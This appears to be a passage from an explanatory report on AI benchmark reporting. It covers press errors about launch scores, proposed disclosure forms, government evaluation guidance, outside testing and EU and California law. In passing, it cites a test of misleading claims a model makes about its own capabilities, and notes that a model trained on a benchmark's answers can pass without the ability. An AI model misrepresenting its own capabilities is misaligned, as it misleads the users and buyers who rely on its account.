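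Empty cells in a table can cause mistakes too. In OpenAI's table, Claude Opus 5 has 70% on the hacking test ExploitBench and 12.5% on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, while both Fable models have dashes. Zeeb attributes both scores to Fable 5.1. The article also moves two scores on a coding index one column to the left and describes another score as appearing "without a model attribution". Most likely, the dashes disappeared when someone copied the table, so the remaining numbers lined up with the wrong models. A security team that relied on the article would think Fable 5.1 had done badly on SRE-Bench, although OpenAI published no Fable score for that test.

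Numbers from a draft can stay in circulation after the draft has been replaced. The New Stack, a technology news site, gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3. Zeeb noticed this and guessed that the score came from a different harness, but it was the maximum-effort result from the same one. Fortune printed the published score as 99.99%, and TNW and 凤凰网 repeated that figure, although OpenAI's post and ARC Prize's launch results page both give 99.9%. The difference is trivial here, but the repetition suggests that later stories relied on Fortune's article and didn't check the number at its source.

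Readers can also misunderstand a score that is reported correctly. TNW's launch story reported that Astra's "hallucination rate" had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. Those figures match OpenAI's statement that, in a test of misleading claims a model makes about its own capabilities, Astra makes such claims a third as often as Sol. Many readers will instead take them to mean that Astra makes something up in about 4% of its answers. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for Sol. That test measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, so 51% doesn't mean that half of Astra's answers are false. Both tests show a large improvement, but neither gives the error rate that a customer should expect in ordinary use.

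凤凰网's headline says that OpenAI was caught cheating on GPT-6's scores, but the article documents changes to scores, which don't by themselves show cheating. The same article also contains hype, telling readers that people inside OpenAI regard Astra as the first true AGI and looking forward to the company's next event.

All these cases came to light because they involved a famous launch, an outlet's own admission or an error that is easy to check. They show what kinds of mistakes happen, but not how common they are. Measuring that would require checking every number in a random sample of launch stories against its source.

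### Do readers act on the scores?

Some readers check the numbers carefully. Within hours of the launch, intenex, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, called the ARC-AGI-3 row "extremely misleading" because Sol's 7.8% came from a different harness. Intenex quoted an estimate that Sol would have scored about 30% in Astra's harness. The quoted sentence isn't in the September 5 version of OpenAI's post. It may have come from an earlier version, or from Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who gave the same estimate on Hacker News.

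Readers can agree on the facts and still disagree about what they mean. In the comment, intenex argued that the result was valid anyway, because the standard harness handicaps models unreasonably, and that Astra and its harness together must effectively be AGI. ARC Prize declined to draw that conclusion from the same scores, pointing out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

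Willison reported Artificial Analysis's results on launch day and planned to write more after getting access to the model. This makes sense for developers, who can try the model on the work they need it for. But people who write publicly about model launches are probably more careful than the average reader, so they are a poor guide to how most customers choose.

Forlini writes that topping the leaderboards can help a company win customers and sometimes recruit engineers and researchers. That is plausible, and companies act as if they believe it. But it's impossible to tell how large the effect is from a launch like Astra's, because the price, features and publicity change along with the scores, and any of these could increase sales.

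Different scores would support different decisions. Someone who saw only Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9% would conclude that Astra was vastly better. But both models scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and TNW reports that Astra cost 75% more per task at maximum effort. On Artificial Analysis's coding agent index, Astra scored two points higher than Sol at about the same cost. A company that wants an agent for unfamiliar, game-like problems might reasonably pay for Astra, while one with general office work might keep Sol. It is unknown how many customers chose the wrong model because of the headline number.

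The evidence is better on how people read uncertainty in charts, and it includes the experiments on fading error bars that Arawjo cites. Those results are about reading charts in general, so they don't show that fading bars would change which AI model a company buys.

A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether more detail about benchmark scores helps readers. Researchers could show one group of developers a release table as published, and a second group the same table with margins of error and the harness used for each score. Both groups would then choose a model for a specific job and state how confident they were. The extra information would have helped if the second group chose better models, or was less confident when two scores were nearly tied. The test should use real tasks on which the researchers already know how well each model performs, so that they can tell whether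 readers made better choices or only became more cautious.

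## Which standards and rules would improve disclosure?

A company could remove much of the doubt about a published score by reporting a few more facts beside it, such as the number of trials and the level of reasoning effort. Researchers have designed standard forms for this, and several governments have published guidance that recommends similar disclosures, but companies are free to ignore both. The AI laws in the European Union and California impose duties, but these mostly concern dangerous capabilities and barely cover the comparison table in a release post.

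### Standard forms for reporting a score

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers related to evaluation reporting and presents a short form designed to fix the problems found. On the form, the developer lists the languages it tested and the kinds of input and output, such as text or images. For each score, it names the benchmark and the metric and describes how it prompted the model. It also names any outsider who assessed the model's risks and links to that assessment.

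The researchers then tried to fill in the form for three released models using public documents. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, they found 13 capability scores, including 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, but couldn't determine the metric or prompting method for any of them. Alibaba wrote in its release post for Qwen3 that it had trained the model on 119 languages, but didn't make clear which ones it had tested. The developers of OLMo 2, an open-source model with fuller documentation than most, reported safety as a single average across six datasets, so readers couldn't tell whether a good average hid a poor result on toxicity, for example.

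Some of these gaps matter little, since the metric for a multiple-choice test is almost certainly the share of correct answers. It matters more that the form has no field for the number of trials, the margin of error or the harness. A company could complete every line and still leave readers unable to judge a two-point lead. Dhar and colleagues call the format preliminary and say that its usefulness still needs testing.

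Their framework also includes a procedure for disputing scores. The developer would provide a complaint form, name the team that handles complaints, publish response deadlines and correct confirmed errors. When OpenAI changed and then restored scores in its GPT-6 Astra post, this procedure would have let critics request an explanation of each edit and expect an answer by a known date.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluation Cards* that developers have rarely adopted forms like this. Their software instead collects existing results from leaderboards, testing tools and other public sources, and shows what is missing. For each result, it checks whether someone else could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score and whether other sources agree, but it gives no grades. Researchers can see the missing settings by name, while other readers get a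 sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

The software also labels every score with its metric, the benchmark, the part of the benchmark used, and the source. For example, it identifies the score in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" as accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500, as listed by Artificial Analysis. Similar labels on the OSWorld 2.0 scores in September's release posts would have shown readers that the companies had used different sets of tasks.

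### What the collected results show

In a collection of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. They also compared 180 cases in which both the developer and an outsider had reported a result for the same model and benchmark. On average, the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings, compared with 0.0% for the developers' entries.

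Developers may disclose more than that zero suggests, because the figures cover only what reached the database. A collection built largely by software can miss a setting that a company mentions in a footnote or deep in a system card. The check is also narrow, because for ordinary tests it requires only the temperature and the maximum output length. Disclosing the number of trials doesn't affect whether a result passes. The comparison is still mild evidence that outsiders document their settings better, at least in a form that software can read.

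Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold that the researchers chose. In one extreme case, Artificial Analysis lists a score of 76.4% for Alibaba's QwQ-32B on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, while a Hugging Face leaderboard lists 12.0%. The two sources almost certainly prompted the model or calculated the score differently.

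The threshold doesn't account for chance. If a model's score on a 113-task test varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, two single runs with identical settings will differ by more than five points about 12% of the time. Some of the 94 disagreements may therefore be due to chance. Many others probably have another cause, which readers can't find when the settings are missing.

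### Official guidance

Canada's industry department has published reporting advice on behalf of an international network of government testing bodies. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is addressed to everyone who evaluates models, including the companies that build them. It proposes that they disclose at least the following:

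- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it is relevant to
- what they measured and how
- the model's version and settings
- the limits of the result, including its statistical uncertainty
- any conflict of interest

ISED wants almost all evaluations to include confidence intervals, which OpenAI's table for Astra lacks.

The department also says evaluators should withhold dangerous questions and answers, methods for getting around safeguards, and enough of the test to prevent contamination. It suggests giving more detail to governments and other trusted bodies than to the public. These limits address a reasonable objection companies have to disclosure, since a company can publish a margin of error for a bioweapons test without publishing the questions.

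In the United States, NIST released the draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026, mainly for developers, outside testers and organisations that use AI. The draft suggests giving margins of error, qualifying claims and reporting results for individual tasks. It also describes the release of transcripts, the full records of a model's work, as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports reporting individual task results and releasing transcripts, and asks evaluators to also report how much the outcome of each task varies between runs. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

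The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (July 2026) gives outside testers more detailed instructions from governments. Testers should keep complete logs and record the reasoning effort, the number of trials, the company whose servers ran the model and whether safeguards were on. They should also adjust prompts and settings on one part of a benchmark and report the score from another part, typically 20% to 30% of the questions.

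That last rule prevents a tester from picking the settings that happened to do best on the reported questions, but it makes scores on a small benchmark less precise. On the 113-task coding test DeepSWE, it would leave 23 to 34 tasks for the final score. For a score like Astra's 74.1%, the standard error of a single run would rise from about 4 points to between 7.5 and 9. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb. For a test this small, it would be better to choose the settings on a different benchmark and keep all 113 tasks for the score.

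Another piece of advice is that testers should compare their early results with the developer's published score and investigate any large discrepancy, in case a faulty server has weakened the model. This is sensible, but it could make outside scores less independent, because testers who look for mistakes only when the scores disagree will tend to end up agreeing with the developer. Checking some of the matching results just as carefully would reduce this bias.

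The July document doesn't cover tests of agents, although many of its practices apply to them, or the interpretation of results. Many rows in current release tables are therefore outside its scope. It also still relied on NIST's January draft. A formal standard for documenting models was at an even earlier stage. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) invited comments on how to include descriptions of tests.

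### One score on a standard record

The table below combines fields from the two forms and the official guidance, and fills them in with what OpenAI published alongside its DeepSWE score.

| Field | Entry for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Benchmark and version | DeepSWE v1.1 |
| Score and metric | 74.1% of tasks solved |
| Who ran the test | OpenAI, which sells the model |
| Where the model ran | A research environment or the programming interface |
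| Reasoning effort | The level with the highest score, which OpenAI doesn't name |
| Number of trials | Empty |
| Margin of error | Empty |
| Result for each task | Empty |

For OpenAI's result, three of the eight fields are empty and two are vague. The entry for Anthropic's 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 on the same benchmark would be more complete, because Anthropic reports five trials and states the effort level. OpenAI must already have the missing information or be able to calculate it from its logs, so cost can't be the reason for leaving it out.

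Epoch AI's page for SWE-bench Verified shows how an outside evaluator can document a test over time. Epoch AI describes the test environment, including the steps that stop a model from looking up the human solution. It also dates each change and notes, for example, that a March 2026 update shouldn't affect existing scores. A company could keep the same kind of log for its release tables.

### Should someone else run the tests?

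Better records would show that two companies tested their models differently, but they wouldn't make the tests alike. Benjamin Arnav proposes having outsiders run the tests. Arnav wrote OpenAI's February 2026 post about faults in SWE-bench Verified, although the page credits only OpenAI.

*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* (Arnav, 2026) suggests that companies give an outside organisation access to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, at least a week before release. The company would choose the benchmarks, and the outside organisation would run them by a standard method and publish the results on launch day. If the company preferred its own harness, the outside organisation could test the model both ways and report both scores. ARC Prize did this for Astra, and readers learned far more from the two results than they would have from either alone.

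The proposal would largely remove differences in setup, but a company could still request only the benchmarks it expected to win on. The outsider could prevent this by running a fixed core set on every model and letting companies add to it.

Arnav compares the plan with Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers at first complained that no car could achieve the top rating. Volvo earned it five months later, and manufacturers now take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. Euro NCAP has also made its tests harder over the years and tells buyers not to compare ratings from different periods, and AI evaluators will have to do both.

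The comparison with car crash tests has two weak points. A crash tester can buy a car from a dealer, while most AI models stay on the company's servers, where the company can change them after the test. Carmakers can also know every detail of a crash test in advance without invalidating it, because the car still has to protect the dummy, whereas a model that has seen a benchmark's answers can pass without having the ability being tested. AI testers therefore have to keep their questions secret and regularly add new ones, which makes their work more expensive to sustain.

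Arnav's other precedent is financial auditing, in which the United States developed common accounting rules after the Great Depression and created a board to oversee auditors in 2002. But a financial auditor checks accounts the company has prepared, so the closest equivalent in AI would be an outsider who inspects the company's logs, reruns a sample of tasks and confirms that the published table matches both. This would be cheaper and faster than rerunning every benchmark, and it would catch undisclosed retries and copying mistakes. It wouldn't make scores from different companies comparable unless the companies first agreed on common methods. Arnav suggests such an agreement as a temporary measure, along with a joint report covering current and older models.

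### Cost, secrecy and delay

The cost looks manageable for a large developer. Five trials of Claude Fable 5 on DeepSWE cost about $12,000. At that price per benchmark, testing one model on 40 benchmarks would cost $480,000, or nearly $1 million with two harnesses. Some tests cost far more, including ARC Prize's runs of Astra. A nonprofit that tests dozens of models couldn't afford this without help, so the companies would probably have to pay most of the cost.

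Arnav wants an outside tester to have several funders, including governments and donors, and no company to be essential to its budget or represented on its board. That would help, but the tester would also need rules that keep funders from seeing the questions, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to its problems.

Secrecy is a problem for both sides. The company has to let outsiders use an unreleased model, and the owner of a private benchmark has to send its questions to the company's servers. Having to send its questions kept ARC Prize from running its verified tests on Fable 5. Arnav hopes outsiders could run one company's private tests on its rivals' models, but those questions would also pass through the rivals' servers. Every company would have to promise not to keep the questions, and an outsider would find it hard to check that promise.

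Companies would probably object most to the delay. Rivals sometimes launch within days of each other, and a company that improved its model after submitting it would have to wait for new tests or publish scores for an older version. A small delay seems justified to get reliable scores for a product that many businesses will use for months, but a company may lose customers if its rivals don't wait too.

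The tester would also have to confirm that the company released the model it had submitted, which Arnav acknowledges is difficult. One method is to repeat part of the test through the public service after the launch. If the tester averaged four runs on DeepSWE before the release and four afterwards, and scores varied from run to run as assumed above, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about five points. It would easily detect a gap as large as the one Epoch AI found for o3 on FrontierMath, but a company could weaken its model slightly without the tester noticing.

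In July 2026, NIST announced a small government programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, which tests models on data that their developers can't see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* reports that it will start with models that interpret images in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. Researchers can contribute datasets, and developers can submit models and learn how they compare with rivals under the same scoring rules. Participation is voluntary, and NIST warns against drawing broad conclusions from the few early tests. The programme may show whether companies will accept blind testing, but it won't soon replace the coding and office-work scores in release posts.

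### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require companies to report on some of their tests.

| Rule | What the company must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53, for general-purpose models | How it tested the model, and the results of its evaluation | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| AI Act, Article 55 and Annex XI, for models with "systemic risk" | Its evaluation strategy in detail, with criteria, metrics and results, and its adversarial testing | The same authorities, on request |
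| EU code of practice, safety chapter, for the same models | The model's systemic risks and the evaluations used to assess them | The AI Office; the public gets a summary only where the risks make one necessary |
| SB 53, for large developers' frontier models | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The public, by the time of release |

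Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts some open-source models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that Appendix 3 of the safety chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity (the result is sound), external validity (it applies beyond the test) and reproducibility (it holds up when someone repeats the evaluation).

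Most release posts would not meet these demands, but they apply to tests of systemic risk. Article 53 is broader and doesn't limit "the results of its evaluation" to safety, so ordinary capability scores may well belong in the file a company keeps for regulators. The public has no right to see that file. Neither the Act nor the code requires a company to report a margin of error, test rivals' models at their best settings or explain a blank cell in its comparison table.

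The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company can include the required information in its system card. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The law requires summaries of results but doesn't specify trial counts, margins of error or test settings.

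SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That ban doesn't cover a claim to have the best coding model, but general advertising law might. EU rules on comparative advertising require an objective comparison of relevant and verifiable features, and the US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims. But a regulator would have trouble proving deception when the scores are accurate and a footnote mentions that the settings differed.

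New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, places similar duties on large developers from January 1, 2027. It also focuses on severe harm, so it won't fill this gap. SB 53 could indirectly improve benchmark reporting. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they incorporate national and international standards. If NIST's guidance became an accepted standard, a company would have to explain how it used that guidance in its safety tests, and might then find it easier to apply the same methods to its other scores.

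### Are companies becoming more open?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known measure of AI companies' transparency, suggests that disclosure has not steadily improved. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies out of 100, and the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

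The fall in scores exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, because the researchers had added harder questions and new companies. The index also covers training data, computing power and the effects of models after release, so a company could report its benchmarks perfectly and still get a low score. Even so, the 2025 results give no sign that the progress of 2024 continued by itself.

Arnav expects competition to improve disclosure, because once one company submits its models to outsiders, it can advertise its openness, and customers will ask why the others refuse. But Anthropic already discloses more about its trials than OpenAI does, and it has probably gained little from this so far because few customers read system cards. A company that reports wide margins of error beside its scores may even look less capable than a rival that reports none.

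Companies have good reasons to withhold dangerous questions and private test sets, and ISED accepts that overly rigid standards could encourage gaming. These concerns don't apply to disclosing the number of trials or the effort level, which reveal nothing useful to an attacker or a competitor.

Outside pressure could give companies more reason to disclose. *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a new organisation, Guidelight AI Standards, that assesses companies' safety practices and publishes the results. Arnav thinks buyers have more power, since governments and large businesses could require outside testing before they sign a contract. As a simpler first step, buyers could ask suppliers to complete the eight fields above for every score in their bids. This would give suppliers that want the contract a reason to answer, without new legislation.
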